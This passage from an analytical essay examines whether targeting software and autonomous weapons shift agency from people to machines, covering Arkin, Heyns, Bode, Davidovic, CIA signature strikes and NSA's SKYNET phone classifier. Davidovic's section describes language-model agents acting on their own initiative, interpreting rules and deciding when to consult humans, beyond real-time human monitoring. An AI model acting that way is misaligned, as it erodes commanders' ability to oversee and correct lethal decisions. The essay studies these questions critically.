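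His evidence about soldiers comes mainly from a 2006 survey of US troops in Iraq by the Surgeon General's office. About 10% of soldiers and marines said they had mistreated non-combatants, which included damaging property or hitting or kicking someone unnecessarily. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so. About 17% agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents, and 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant.

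These figures show that people under fire often fall short, but there was little evidence about how machines would compare. Arkin's group built a prototype called an ethical governor and tested it in simulation. Before the robot fires, the governor checks the planned attack against prohibitions drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and blocks the attack if it would break one. It also blocks the attack unless a human commander has given an order that requires it. In a chapter for a collection from UNODA (2017), the UN's disarmament office, Arkin admitted that such rules are abstract, open to interpretation and sometimes in conflict. He thought battlefield use was probably "a decade or two away", or between about 2027 and 2037. He also listed telling fighters from civilians among the problems that engineers had yet to solve. Until they solve it, a robot could stay calm and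 still shoot the wrong person.

The argument is strongest for infantry and weakest for the strikes discussed so far, because a drone crew in Nevada or a planner at headquarters is not in danger and removing fear gains little. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy*, Arkin worries that distance may lead drone operators into "numbed killing", because it cuts them off from the results of what they do. Brennan expected the same distance to make people more careful. Both could be right, since the effect may differ between crews or change over time within one crew.

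Arkin wants these weapons used only in narrow situations and alongside soldiers, which is a more limited proposal than his critics sometimes suppose. He supported a moratorium until the weapons could meet international standards, and he insists that a human must always bear responsibility for their use. In *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) defend such weapons without appealing to better outcomes as Arkin does. They treat the fair distribution of risk as the main moral question and responsibility as secondary.

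### The argument from authorisation

Behind the statements by Cooper and Fecteau is an argument that neither sets out in full. It can be written as follows:

1. Whoever authorises an attack is responsible for it.
2. A person authorises every attack that software helps to plan.
3. Whoever is responsible for an attack is the one acting.
4. So people are still the ones acting, and agency has not moved to the machine.

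The first premise is sensible as a rule for armies, because a commander who could blame the software would have less reason to check it. Outsiders mostly have to take the second premise on trust, but suppose it is true.

The third premise is the weakest, because people can be responsible for things they did not choose. A navy may hold a captain responsible for a collision that happened while he was asleep and another officer was steering. This is a good rule because it gives captains a reason to train their officers, but it does not mean the captain chose the course. Similarly, a commander can be fully responsible for a strike whose target the software effectively chose. The argument may therefore establish who is to blame but not how much of the decision people have handed to the software.

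Defenders could answer that by "authorise" they mean a real decision, in which the person understands the case and could refuse it. The third premise then seems much more plausible. But the second becomes a factual claim that somebody has to check for each strike, because a signature alone no longer counts. The hypothetical reviewer who caught only 5% of errors signed off on every strike but hardly affected the outcome.

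What the person authorises also matters. Cooper is talking about decisions on what to shoot and when. Arkin, in the UNODA chapter, says that a human is still in the loop "at the highest level" even with an autonomous weapon, because a commander defines its mission. If approving a mission is enough, people are "still deciding" whenever anyone has switched a weapon on, and the phrase applies equally to Maven and to a robot that hunts for targets by itself. Strawser plainly wants more human involvement than that.

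### Whether empty review can be repaired

Some defenders accept that approval can become a formality. Fecteau himself warns in Global Security Review that a confident recommendation encourages people to agree instead of looking closely. He proposes doctrine that puts human judgement ahead of the software's advice. Dean Korsak, a retired Air Force officer who pressed for an inquiry into a deadly US strike in Syria in 2019, told Task & Purpose that good data, robust validation and human oversight are all essential. On this view, if a reviewer approves everything, the army has trained its staff badly or given them a bad procedure. It can correct that, as it would correct careless map-reading, without giving up the software.

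This reply is fair, and the history of the drone programme partly supports it. If officials rarely objected to names in 2012 because the review was a formality, software was probably not the cause.

The pace of strikes is a difficulty for this view, though perhaps a smaller one than it seems. In a sworn declaration that Task & Purpose confirmed as authentic, the Pentagon's chief AI officer put the pace in Iran at 2,000 targets in 96 hours, or about one every three minutes. If each target needed half an hour of one reviewer's time, the work would take 1,000 hours, which about 31 people could do in eight-hour shifts over the four days. An army able to launch 2,000 munitions can find that many reviewers. It would need more if analysts and lawyers each took half an hour, and it could not divide the commander's work in the same way, but the pace alone did not force anyone to approve targets without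 reviewing them.

Armies do not buy this software to hire more reviewers, however. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that a team of 20 using Maven did targeting work in 2022 that had taken 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003. Some of the work saved must be clerical, since such systems spare people from typing the same information into several programs. If nearly all of it was clerical, the 20 may have as much time to think about each target as their predecessors had. If the 2,000 included people who compared sources and noticed errors, the army has also removed some of its checks, and better training for the remaining 20 would only partly replace them.

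The reply also assumes that trained people with enough time catch a machine's mistakes. Researchers have tested this assumption on military cadets, among others. An army could test its own staff by planting errors. If staff still missed most of the errors after better training and with more time, the problem would be how the work is divided between person and machine, and more training would probably not fix it.

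## The view that machine selection changes who is acting

Critics of machine selection think that software which picks out people to attack is doing a job that the weapon's user once did, so better training and more time for reviewers would not satisfy them. Some of these critics write about autonomous weapons and others about decision-support systems. The two arguments are separate, so refuting one does not refute the other.

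Most of these critics claim that machine selection of targets differs in kind from earlier advances in weapons. A longer-range missile differs from an older one only in degree, because a person still picks the target. Christof Heyns, a South African law professor, was the UN special rapporteur when he wrote *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns 2013). He argued that earlier revolutions such as gunpowder gave armies more powerful weapons, but that autonomous weapons would bring "a change in the identity of those who use them".

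### Earlier objections about distance

Objections to armed drones came first and were mostly about distance. Philip Alston, Heyns's predecessor at the UN, warned in a 2010 report on targeted killing that crews who see the battlefield only on a screen might come to treat killing like a video game. The French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou argued in *A Theory of the Drone* (2013) that when only one side can die, the fighting is closer to a hunt than to combat. In Alston's example, a person still picks the target and fires, however casually, so it gives no reason to think anyone else is acting.

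Heyns saw drones as the first of two steps, with autonomous weapons as the second. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), he wrote that drone crews are physically absent from the place where they use force, and that users of autonomous weapons would be psychologically absent too, because they would not decide on the spot whom to attack. He made a similar distinction when he presented his 2013 report, saying that drones still have a human who decides to use lethal force (UN News, *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*). On his account, then, the CIA's drones did not change who was acting.

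### Three meanings of agency

Whether a machine can act depends on what "acting" means, and writers on this subject use the word "agency" in at least three ways.

The weakest sense of acting is causing an outcome, which a flood can do. A stronger sense is selecting among options, which means taking in information about several possibilities and processing it in a way that settles which one is selected. A chess program does this without wanting to win. The most demanding sense is being answerable for reasons, which means being able to explain a choice, understand an objection to it and accept blame.

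| | Causes the death | Selects the victim | Can answer for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Yes | Barely, since it only reacts to weight or contact | No |
| CIA Predator | Yes | No, people did | No |
| Software that ranks targets for approval | In part | In part | No |
| Autonomous weapon | Yes | Yes | No |
| Person who chooses a target and fires | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The arguments of Heyns, the philosopher Peter Asaro and the campaign group Human Rights Watch depend on the claim that an autonomous weapon selects targets. All three object that it cannot answer for its choices. Ingvild Bode and Jovana Davidovic, who write about decision support, also need software to do some of the selecting, though a person may make the final decision. None of these arguments requires a machine that can answer for its reasons, and those of Alston and Chamayou do not require a machine that selects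 at all.

### The weapon in place of its user

Heyns asked whether autonomous weapons can choose targets as well as people do, and whether they should be allowed to even if they can. For the first question he suggested a kind of Turing test, in which experts try to tell from the results of attacks which ones a machine planned. He admitted that soldiers obey the laws of war so poorly that a machine might do better, but he still concluded that machines should not be allowed to choose targets.

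His reason was that a human being should decide to allow a death before it happens, and take moral responsibility for it. "Machines lack morality and mortality," he wrote in 2013, so they should not have power over human life. He pointed out that people let machines call the lines in sport but not judge court cases, and that legal systems avoid trying defendants in their absence. His objection applies to killing enemy soldiers as much as to killing civilians.

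Dignity here means a worth that every person has and that others must respect. *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (Sharkey, 2018) describes Heyns's view that a person targeted by such a weapon is treated as an object to destroy and has no chance of appealing to the attacker's humanity. Heyns also thought that the people in whose name the machine kills lose some dignity, because they give up the chance to make a moral decision.

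Human Rights Watch (2024) similarly warned that with an autonomous weapon, the machine and not its operator would determine "where, when, or against what force is applied". In another text, it argues that machines cannot respect the value of a life because they are not alive, and that their algorithms "reduce people to data points".

Asaro reaches the same conclusion from the law. As Sharkey reports his argument, the rules of war need interpretation, unlike the rules of chess. Under the ICRC's guidance, civilians lose their protection only if what they do is harmful enough, causes the harm directly, and is meant to help one side against the other. To apply this to a man loading crates onto a truck, someone has to work out what is in the crates and why he is loading them. Asaro infers that the law assumes a human will weigh the evidence and consider other explanations. Heyns adds that, on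 this argument, any death resulting from a machine's decision is arbitrary.

Asaro has shown that the rules need an interpreter, but not that the interpreter must be human. Software based on language models can now work with loosely worded instructions, so the contrast with chess is weaker than it was when he wrote in 2012. Such software may not interpret the law correctly, and Sharkey doubts that machines will ever understand people well enough to do so. But if they did, Asaro would have to rely on the moral claim that only a human may decide to kill, which is the dignity argument again.

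### Artillery, landmines and the dignity argument

The dignity argument runs roughly like this:

1. It is wrong to kill someone unless a person has judged that this individual may be attacked.
2. An autonomous weapon kills individuals about whom nobody has made that judgement.
3. So it is wrong to use such a weapon against people, even if it makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

Most artillery fire seems to be wrong under the first premise. A gunner who shells a trench rarely knows who is in it, and nobody has considered each man individually. Critics could loosen the premise so that a judgement about the whole group is enough, for example that everyone in the trench is an enemy soldier. Artillery fire would then be acceptable, but so would sending an autonomous weapon into an area where the commander has good reason to expect only enemy soldiers.

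Heyns accepts the comparison with landmines and says the absence of a human decision is one reason states banned them. But elsewhere in the same report he links the ban to the rule against weapons with indiscriminate effects, which exists to protect civilians. A mine that killed only soldiers would not break that rule. The ban is therefore weak evidence that states accept the dignity argument.

A better reply for the critics is that an autonomous weapon, unlike artillery, sorts people. A gunner knows when he fires that the shell will not distinguish among the people in the trench. An autonomous weapon measures the people it finds and attacks those who fit a description, which is what Human Rights Watch means by reducing people to data points.

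This reply avoids condemning artillery, but it has trouble with signature strikes, in which analysts chose unidentified people as targets because of their behaviour. If sorting people offends dignity, human analysts can commit the offence too. If the offence is that no human judges the target, signature strikes did not commit it, whatever else was wrong with them. Critics can say that the offence requires both sorting and the absence of a human judge, but then they need to explain why sorting is so much worse when software does it.

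Some versions of the argument also apply to piloted drones. Sharkey describes another critic, Ulgen, who objects that autonomous weapons keep their users safe while putting their targets at greater risk, and who mentions the burns that certain Hellfire missiles inflict. The CIA's drone crews were also safe when they fired Hellfires.

Sharkey herself supports a ban. She concludes that autonomous weapons offend dignity in several ways but that other weapons do too, and she advises campaigners not to rely on dignity alone. Heyns could accept this without giving up much, since an argument against autonomous weapons can be right even if it also condemns artillery. But he would lose the claim that dignity separates autonomous weapons from all earlier ones, which he needs to show a difference in kind.

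Heyns acknowledged that his position could lead to more civilian deaths. If soldiers attacking a town would kill 20 civilians by mistake and an autonomous weapon would kill 10, he would send the soldiers, though the ten additional people killed might well have preferred the machine. He tries to make this easier to accept by comparing it with courts, where many people would refuse a machine judge even if it convicted fewer innocent people. But a defendant gets a hearing, whereas a soldier may lawfully shoot an enemy from ambush without one, and Heyns asks for deliberation only where it may be feasible. The comparison is more convincing for the planned killing of a named suspect, when officials have weeks to consider the file, than for a firefight.

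### Whether something without intentions can act

Heyns wrote in 2013 that a robot's autonomy is nothing like free will or moral agency. A defender of autonomous weapons can use this against him by arguing that a machine without a will is still a weapon, and that the commander who switched it on is still its user. Heyns granted that people would remain in a "wider loop", in which they set the goals and activate the machine.

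In 2017 he replied that autonomous weapons can do things their users cannot foresee, which gives them something that might resemble free will. This is not a good reply, because an army that lays a mine cannot foresee who will step on it either. If a commander could not foresee who would be hit, then the commander did not choose the victim, but it does not follow that the machine did.

The critics' argument is stronger when it doesn't rely on free will. Suppose a weak chess player enters a program in a tournament and it moves a bishop. The player wanted to win, but the program chose the bishop over the knight because of how it evaluated the position. Likewise, a commander may order an autonomous weapon to destroy military vehicles in a valley. He intends to hit military vehicles in general, but the software determines which ones it attacks and whether a farmer's lorry counts as a military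 vehicle.

So a machine without intentions can select targets, but it cannot answer for the selection. This makes Heyns's line from 2017, "The weapon may now become the warrior", an overstatement, because a warrior can refuse an order or explain why he obeyed it. In the situation Heyns describes, nobody does the warrior's job any more, at least not for the individual victim. From Heyns's point of view, that is arguably worse than a new kind of warrior, and it leads to the responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly take the blame for a wrongful death.

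### Agency spread between people and software

In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025), Bode, a professor of international relations at the University of Southern Denmark, defines human agency as the capacity to act and to make reasoned choices. She argues that agency becomes "distributed" when officers work with AI, even if no weapon is autonomous. It comes out of the interaction between people and software, and nobody can understand it by studying either one alone.

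Bode contrasts this with the thinking of the American and British armed forces, which tend to assume that people are better at some tasks and machines at others, so a commander can divide the work between them and stay in charge. She argues that the software also changes how the commander thinks. It can search far more data than any staff could, but its results lack much of the context that people use to make sense of behaviour. She warns that a human at the end of such a process may be "ornamental".

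In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Anna Greipl, a researcher at the Geneva Academy, gives the example of software that would look for threats by analysing how people walk. Its developers would have to assume what normal walking looks like, and the software might flag a civilian who walks differently because of a disability. An officer who shared the developers' assumptions would be unlikely to notice the mistake. Although he would have the final say, the developers would have made part of the choice before he saw anything.

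Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks that leaves autonomous weapons aside, argues that officers who cannot test the software's conclusions are applying the law to information that may be wrong in ways the screen does not show. It also argues that an army adopting AI to attack faster cannot use lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions. This is sensible, but it treats the army as the one acting throughout. The army chose the speed, and an officer who has ten seconds for each target is working under that choice.

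In an essay in *Myth, Power, and Agency* (2025), a collection by Csernatoni, Broeders and colleagues, the political theorist Elke Schwarz argues that people who claim special knowledge of AI's future gain power over political priorities, including in defence. When technology leaders describe AI as a powerful force in its own right, they draw attention away from their own part in building it and from the money they stand to make. Her argument fits Bode's view that influence over military decisions is widely spread. By the same reasoning, critics who say that the machine decided may be shielding the people who designed and bought it.

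### Agents built on language models

*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) makes the most far-reaching argument about decision support. Davidovic, a philosopher at the University of Iowa and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, considers agents built on large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots. Such an agent takes a goal written in plain language and plans the steps towards it. It then uses a tool, such as a database or a sensor, checks the result, and repeats the process until it determines that the goal is met.

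In her example, a commander says that a hostage may be in one of several trucks and asks which one. Older software can search only for things its engineers planned for. An agent could find that three cameras had picked up a patch of blue matching the hostage's clothes, and give a probable answer with its reasoning.

Davidovic thinks that four features make these agents attractive to armies, and that each one moves choices away from people:

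- **Initiative.** The agent can send another drone to look at something without asking, and it decides when to consult a human.
- **Interpretation.** It works out what vague or conflicting reports mean. Even if engineers write a rule about when to ask a human, the language model interprets the rule.
- **Pursuit of goals.** It breaks an order into smaller tasks and changes their priority as events unfold, so the commander's intention may shift along the way.
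- **Memory.** Earlier events affect its later judgements. If it has recorded that shade once altered the apparent colour of an enemy vehicle, it may accept a less certain match next time.

At a minimum, she wants human judgement to be a key part of the explanation of why one target was hit and not another, though she does not demand a human decision at every step. Someone's approval is not enough, even if the strike could not have happened without it. She compares the commander to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that a witness saw someone like the suspect nearby and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that gives him an alibi. The prosecutor charges an innocent man. What the officer left out explains the mistake, even though the prosecutor signed the papers.

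Davidovic expects the reply that people exercised their judgement earlier, when they built and tested the agent. She answers that an agent which revises its plans in response to events can produce results that neither its developers' intentions nor the commander's would explain. She also argues that people could not monitor the agent in real time without help from another AI system, because it makes far too many choices for anyone to follow.

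The prosecutor example is a good argument that a signature does not prove a person decided, but a weaker argument that the person can do nothing. Prosecutors can ask for missing evidence, and defence lawyers will look for it. A commander could tell an analyst to recheck the original video of the one house on the list, which is much less work than following everything the agent did. The analyst might still miss the equivalent of the alibi, since it is hard to search for something without knowing that it exists. But the check would be human judgement about the target, which Davidovic's point about real-time monitoring does not rule out.

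She also switches between two standards. In some passages human judgement must be a "key part" of the explanation, and in another it need only be a part. Her conclusion depends on the stricter standard. The looser one is easy to meet. If a commander orders attacks on the enemy's fuel supply and an agent picks the trucks, the order is part of the reason those trucks burned.

So far this is mostly a forecast. Her main example is Lattice, an Anduril system that merges data from many sensors, but she says there is no public evidence that it runs on such agents. She does cite a January 2026 Pentagon strategy that calls for developing AI agents for uses up to "kill chain execution".

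### Whether the change is one of kind

Bode's account, taken alone, shows a change of degree. She describes distributed agency as a spectrum from human to machine, but doesn't mark the point where a person stops being the one who acts. Agency was also distributed long before AI, since generals have always depended on maps, scouts and staff officers who chose what to pass on. Bode borrows the term "actant" from sociology for whoever or whatever takes part in a process, which would include a pair of binoculars. Agency in that sense amounts to little more than causing an outcome. To show that software is selecting targets, critics need cases in which different software would have led to different ones.

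Bode can reply that enough changes of degree will eventually end a role. In her essay in the collection by Csernatoni and colleagues, she argues that people who are supposed to ensure accountability need authority, information, time and the ability to deliberate. If an army cut the time for each target from 30 minutes to ten, then to one, then to five seconds, each cut would be a matter of degree, but by the end nobody would be reviewing anything. This is a fair reply, but it makes the change of kind depend on working conditions that an army can measure and reverse.

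In a summary of her paper, Davidovic calls language-model agents "categorically different" from earlier tools. The claim has some merit, because replacing a human analyst with an agent can be a change of kind that happens in one step. When a human analyst decides what the commander sees, a person's judgement still explains the choice of target, even if it is not the commander's. If an agent replaces the last such analyst and nobody checks the evidence behind its output, no person's judgement explains why that target came up.

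However, the same step could happen with older software. Davidovic would answer that engineers wrote the rules of older systems in advance, so human judgement still explains what those systems pass on. That is true of a fixed formula but much less true of machine learning, which derives its criteria from examples. If a machine-learning system draws up the target list and nobody examines the evidence, the software already explains the choice of targets, even without a language model.

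The political scientist Jon Lindsay takes the opposite view in the same collection as Bode and Schwarz. He argues that as AI makes prediction easier, armies need more human judgement, because someone has to set the objectives and interpret the rules of engagement. People must still give even a fully automated drone its targeting instructions and decide to use it. He worries more about the anger and rivalry of the people who use the machines than about the machines themselves.

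Davidovic can accept that people give the instructions, because the disagreement is over how much those instructions leave open. An order to destroy a particular bridge leaves software little to choose except the weapon and the route. Under an order to maintain air superiority over a sector, which is one of her own examples, an agent would have to work out what counts as a threat and what to intercept first. The commander can therefore keep almost all of the choice of target under one order and leave most of it to the same software under another.

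## Whether the drone program had already handed decisions to data

By 2008 the CIA was carrying out signature strikes in Pakistan, targeting people based on their behaviour without knowing their names. *Deadly Algorithms*, an essay in the journal Radical Philosophy, argues that such strikes pointed towards a future in which machines calculate whom a state may kill. Defenders of the strikes answer that analysts were judging an enemy from incomplete evidence, as soldiers always have.

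### How analysts matched people to a pattern

*CIA Didn't Always Know Who It Was Killing In Drone Strikes* (Engel and Windrem, 2013), an NBC News investigation, describes two ways the CIA chose targets. In a personality strike, the agency had identified the target through surveillance, intercepted communications and informants. In a signature strike, analysts watched where an unidentified man went and whom he met, phoned or emailed, and searched the data for links to known militants. They might gather this intelligence over days or weeks, according to Serle (2018), who tracked strikes for the Bureau of Investigative Journalism.

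The practice seems to have become public in February 2008. *The Drone War Doctrine We Still Know Nothing About*, a ProPublica article republished by Common Dreams, cites a New York Times report from that month on a change the United States had negotiated with Pakistan. Until then, American operators had to confirm a suspected leader's identity before attacking. Under the change, they could hit, for instance, a convoy that looked like one carrying al-Qaeda or Taliban leaders on the run, if they judged the risk to civilians to be low.

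The government never published a list of the behaviours that counted. Officials gave reporters examples, such as men at a training camp or fighters who might cross the border into Afghanistan. In *Obama's drone war kills 'others,' not just al Qaida leaders*, Landay adds carrying weapons and visiting compounds linked to al-Qaeda leaders. He writes that in some apparent signature strikes, missiles destroyed vehicles a few days after drones had watched them visit the site of an earlier attack.

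Some of these signs are much stronger evidence than others. Spending time at a militant training camp is strong evidence, because few farmers do it. Carrying a rifle is weak evidence, because Pashtun men in the tribal areas have carried weapons for centuries, and militants there dress like everyone else. One official called the test a "reasonable man" standard. Cameron Munter, a former US ambassador to Pakistan, was blunter and said, "The definition is a male between the ages of 20 and 40." He may have been exaggerating for an interviewer, but if he was even roughly right, analysts were adding little judgement.

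Estimates of how common signature strikes were vary. A former senior intelligence official told NBC that officials classified as many as half of the strikes in Pakistan as signature strikes in 2009 and 2010, the height of the campaign. Other unnamed officials have said a majority, and Heller (2013) writes of the "vast majority" in the law journal article *One Hell of a Killing Machine*. Opinio Juris' *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes* (2012), which announced Heller's article, cites a Reuters report that only 8% of 500 militants killed between 2008 and 2010 were top-tier targets.

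The Reuters figure can't establish how many strikes were signature strikes, because a man's rank does not show whether the CIA knew his name. The agency could identify a foot soldier, and a strike on a named leader might also kill his guards. Conversely, a former military official claimed that the CIA killed most of the people on its list without knowing they were there. It reportedly took as many as 16 strikes to kill the Pakistani Taliban leader Baitullah Mehsud, and anyone counting only the dead would mistake the failed attempts for signature strikes. "Up to half" in the peak years is probably the safest estimate, because it reflects how officials classified the strikes.

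### What the leaked records show

Landay's April 2013 article for McClatchy Newspapers drew on copies of top-secret US intelligence reports. In these reports, analysts estimated that the CIA had killed up to 482 people in the 12 months to September 2011. They assessed at least 265 of the dead as Afghan, Pakistani or unknown extremists, not senior al-Qaeda leaders. According to news accounts that Landay also used, six top al-Qaeda leaders were killed in those months.

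Of the 95 strikes recorded for that year, 43 hit groups other than al-Qaeda. At least 15 strikes hit the Haqqani network or places where its fighters were present, killing up to 96 people. The journalist Peter Bergen told the US Senate that strikes in Pakistan had killed 55 confirmed militant leaders between 2004 and April 2013.

Engel and Windrem of NBC reviewed records of 114 strikes between September 2010 and October 2011 that killed about 600 people. The records described the dead only as "other militants" in 26 of those strikes, which caused about a quarter of the deaths. The CIA used that label when it could not determine which group people belonged to. Zenko, in *Refining the Obama Administration's Drone Strike Narrative*, believed NBC had some of the same documents as McClatchy, so the two reports do not independently confirm each other.

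The records contradict the government's claim that it attacked only senior leaders who were plotting against Americans. They are weaker evidence of how the CIA chose people, because it could have picked a low-ranking fighter by name. The deaths of "other militants" are better evidence of that. If the agency couldn't name a man's group after killing him, it probably hadn't known who he was beforehand.

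Only one of the roughly 600 dead appears in NBC's records as a civilian. Officials said that after a strike the CIA reclassified someone as a non-combatant only if most of the evidence showed he had been one. This made it hard for the agency to learn whether its patterns worked. If analysts mistook a trader for a militant and nobody later showed otherwise, he stayed in the records as a militant, and the pattern appeared correct.

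Strikes on named people could also depend on inferences from behaviour. On 18 February 2010, the CIA expected Badruddin Haqqani, the second most senior leader of the Haqqani network, at a relative's funeral. Operators watching the video saw mourners greet one man often and with deference, and saw him oversee the family's private viewing of the body. They reasonably concluded that he was Badruddin, and a missile hit his car after he left. The man was Badruddin's younger brother Mohammad. Friends said he was a religious student, but the US report called him an active member of the network. Landay's account of the mistake mentions no software.

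### Two strikes on unidentified people

On 17 March 2011, drones attacked a gathering at Datta Khel in North Waziristan. US officials told the Associated Press that the group was heavily armed, that some members had links to al-Qaeda and that everyone in the group had behaved like al-Qaeda-linked militants. The records NBC reviewed list 20 to 22 dead, all described as "other militants". A former US official told NBC that the attack was a signature strike.

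Villagers and Pakistani officials said the men were holding a jirga, or community meeting, to negotiate with a small group of militants over mining rights. They said 38 civilians died. Reprieve, a human rights group that represents victims of drone strikes, put the death toll at 41 in *Opaque Transparency* (2016) and said the Pakistani government knew about the meeting in advance. Woods and Serle (2013) found no sign of these civilian deaths in McClatchy's reporting on its leaked documents.

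According to both accounts, militants were at the meeting. From the air, a council of armed tribesmen bargaining with militants may look much like a council of militants. Local knowledge, such as why the men had come, could have told the two apart. Reprieve also reports that Munter tried to stop the strike and that the CIA's station chief went ahead anyway. It cites claims that the agency was retaliating for Pakistan's detention of a CIA contractor, Raymond Davis, who had shot two people dead in Lahore. Nobody has proved this, but if it is true, anger influenced the decision more than any pattern in the data.

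The second case is clearer because the government admitted the mistake. On 15 January 2015, a drone hit a compound in the Shawal Valley and killed two al-Qaeda hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. The administration confirmed that this was a signature strike, according to PBS's *Why the U.S. Doesn't Always Know Who It's Killing in Drone Strikes*. The CIA believed the compound belonged to al-Qaeda but did not know exactly who was inside.

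The rule seems to have been right about the compound. Geographical Imaginations' *More terror from the skies* notes that the strike also killed a deputy leader of al-Qaeda's branch in the Indian subcontinent. But analysts who watch people come and go learn little about prisoners, who presumably never came out, and the rule led to the deaths of two people to whom it did not apply.

The strike came 20 months after the 2013 rules required near certainty that no non-combatant would be hurt. Greg Miller, a Washington Post reporter, said in PBS's *Are signature strikes on al-Qaida still necessary* that it was the clearest sign yet that signature strikes were continuing. Reprieve cites reports that Obama had secretly allowed them to continue in Pakistan. As far as the public record shows, software did not choose the target in either case. People interpreted what they saw, and officials let them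 attack without knowing who was there.

### Phones as evidence

Phone metadata includes who called whom, when, and through which cell tower, but not what was said. In targeting, analysts may use it to locate someone they have already named or to pick out someone nobody had suspected.

The military's drone operations routinely used phone data to locate people. The Intercept published documents showing that drone personnel had a watch list on their screens that linked codes for SIM cards and handsets to particular people. Cora Currier, who reported on the documents, told Democracy Now! (2015) that officials also relied heavily on intercepted communications to work out who a person was and why he mattered. This can lead to mistakes, for example when a suspect lends his phone to a cousin.

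The government says analysts did not rely on any one source. ODNI (2016), a statement by the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, describes analysts combining information from before and after a strike with reports from other sources. Readers cannot tell from the statement how much analysts relied on phone records in any particular case.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, was working on the second purpose in a programme called SKYNET. The Intercept released the programme's June 2012 slides, NSA's *SKYNET*, in 2015. The researchers started with a handful of phones belonging to couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders and wanted to find others that "behave similarly". They searched about 55 million "selectors", or phone identifiers, seen in Pakistan and nowhere else except possibly Afghanistan. Someone with two SIM cards could count twice, so the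 figure is not a count of people. The search also ignored chains of calls from known suspects, so a phone could score highly without ever having been in contact with a known suspect.

The program worked roughly as follows:

1. It reduced each phone's records to 80 measures of behaviour, such as how many cell towers the phone had used and how many calls it received in a day.
2. It learned from examples how the couriers' phones differed from ordinary Pakistani phones.
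3. It gave all 55 million phones a score for how much they resembled a courier's, and ranked them.

The best version used a random forest, a large set of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a phone's behaviour and classifies the phone as courier-like or not. The more trees that classify it as courier-like, the higher its score.

To test this, the researchers had only seven known courier phones. They hid each one in turn, trained the program on the rest and checked how the hidden phone scored. Then they set the threshold so that the program missed half of the hidden courier phones, and measured how many of 100,000 random phones it wrongly flagged. "Tasked" phones in the table are those the NSA had already selected for surveillance.

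| Method | Wrongly flagged, with half of couriers missed | Tasked phones in the top 100 of 55 million |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 0.13 expected |
| Similarity to the average courier | 20% | Not given |
| Random forest, known couriers only | 0.18% | 1 |
| Random forest with extra examples | 0.008% | 6 |

For the extra examples, the researchers searched intelligence reports for the word "courier" and kept the mobile phones with "interesting" travel patterns. Most public criticism concerned the 0.18% false alarm rate in the third row. Popular Science's *Can the NSA's Machines Recognize a Terrorist* calculated that this rate would produce about 99,000 false alarms among 55 million phones.

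### How good the program was

Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* reports the main exchange over SKYNET. Patrick Ball, a data scientist, attacked the use of machine learning to classify people as terrorists from phone metadata. Martin Robbins, writing in The Guardian, questioned whether anyone had used the results to choose targets. Both could be right, since Ball was discussing the statistics and Robbins was discussing their use.

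The slides support several of the statistical doubts. Seven phones are so few that a program that finds four of them could have a true success rate anywhere between about 20% and 90%. The researchers also reported a "mean reciprocal rank" of about one tenth, which is the average of 1 divided by each hidden courier's position in the ranking. One courier in second place, another in fifth and the other five very far down would give the same average, so it doesn't show that couriers usually came about tenth.

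The researchers kept the extra examples partly because those phones travelled in "interesting" ways, so the program partly learned what analysts already thought a courier looked like. Finding tasked phones also doesn't prove that the program found couriers. The expected 0.13 in 100 implies that the NSA was already watching about one phone in 780, or some 70,000 if that rate applied to all 55 million. Most of their users can't have been couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders.

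Among phones that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The program could go wrong in this way because a reporter who covers militants has good reasons to travel much as their couriers do. The slide lists his employer alongside a claim that he belonged to al-Qaeda. Privacy SOS repeats The Intercept's finding that the US government had put him on a watch list.

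The defence is that SKYNET produced leads. The researchers called their results preliminary. A courier is also often more useful alive, because following him may lead to his employer. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), a second set of NSA slides, suggests that this was the aim. It lists questions such as whom a traveller calls on arrival and who else is nearby at the time. The courier model is one of several inputs, along with signs such as frequent changes of SIM card. In the last stage, a "human in the loop" evaluates and prioritises the reports.

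No public evidence shows that SKYNET's output led directly to a strike. According to Just Security, officials probably did not choose targets from that output alone, and such analysis was more likely one of several sources.

### Why rare targets produce long lists of innocents

Couriers are so rare that even the best false-positive rate in the slides, 0.008%, would produce a list made up mostly of innocent people. The slides do not estimate the number of couriers, but suppose there are 100, with one phone each, among the 55 million. At the threshold where the program finds half of them, it would flag 50 couriers' phones and about 4,400 phones belonging to other people.

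In general, if C is the number of couriers, d the share that the program finds, N the number of phones and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flagged phones that belong to couriers is:

C × d ÷ [C × d + (N − C) × f]

Here that share is 50 ÷ 4,450, or about 1.1%. With 1,000 couriers it would be about 10%, and with ten, about 0.1%. At the earlier false-alarm rate of 0.18%, about one flagged phone in 2,000 would belong to one of the 100 couriers. A small false-alarm rate is therefore little help in judging a list's accuracy unless one also knows how rare the targets are.

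A 1.1% hit rate is still impressive for finding leads. Someone picking phones at random would find a courier once in 550,000 tries, so the program improves the odds about 6,000 times. An agency with limited staff would be foolish to ignore that, and it could start with the highest scores instead of working through all 4,450. But 1.1% is far too low to justify killing someone. Without further checking, a drone crew using the same list would almost always strike someone who wasn't a courier.

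To see how much checking it would need, suppose for simplicity that reviewers never reject a real courier.

| Wrong flags that reviewers reject | Innocent phones left | Couriers' phones left | Share that is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,400 | 50 | 1.1% |
| 90% | 440 | 50 | 10% |
| 99% | 44 | 50 | 53% |
| 99.9% | About 4 | 50 | 92% |

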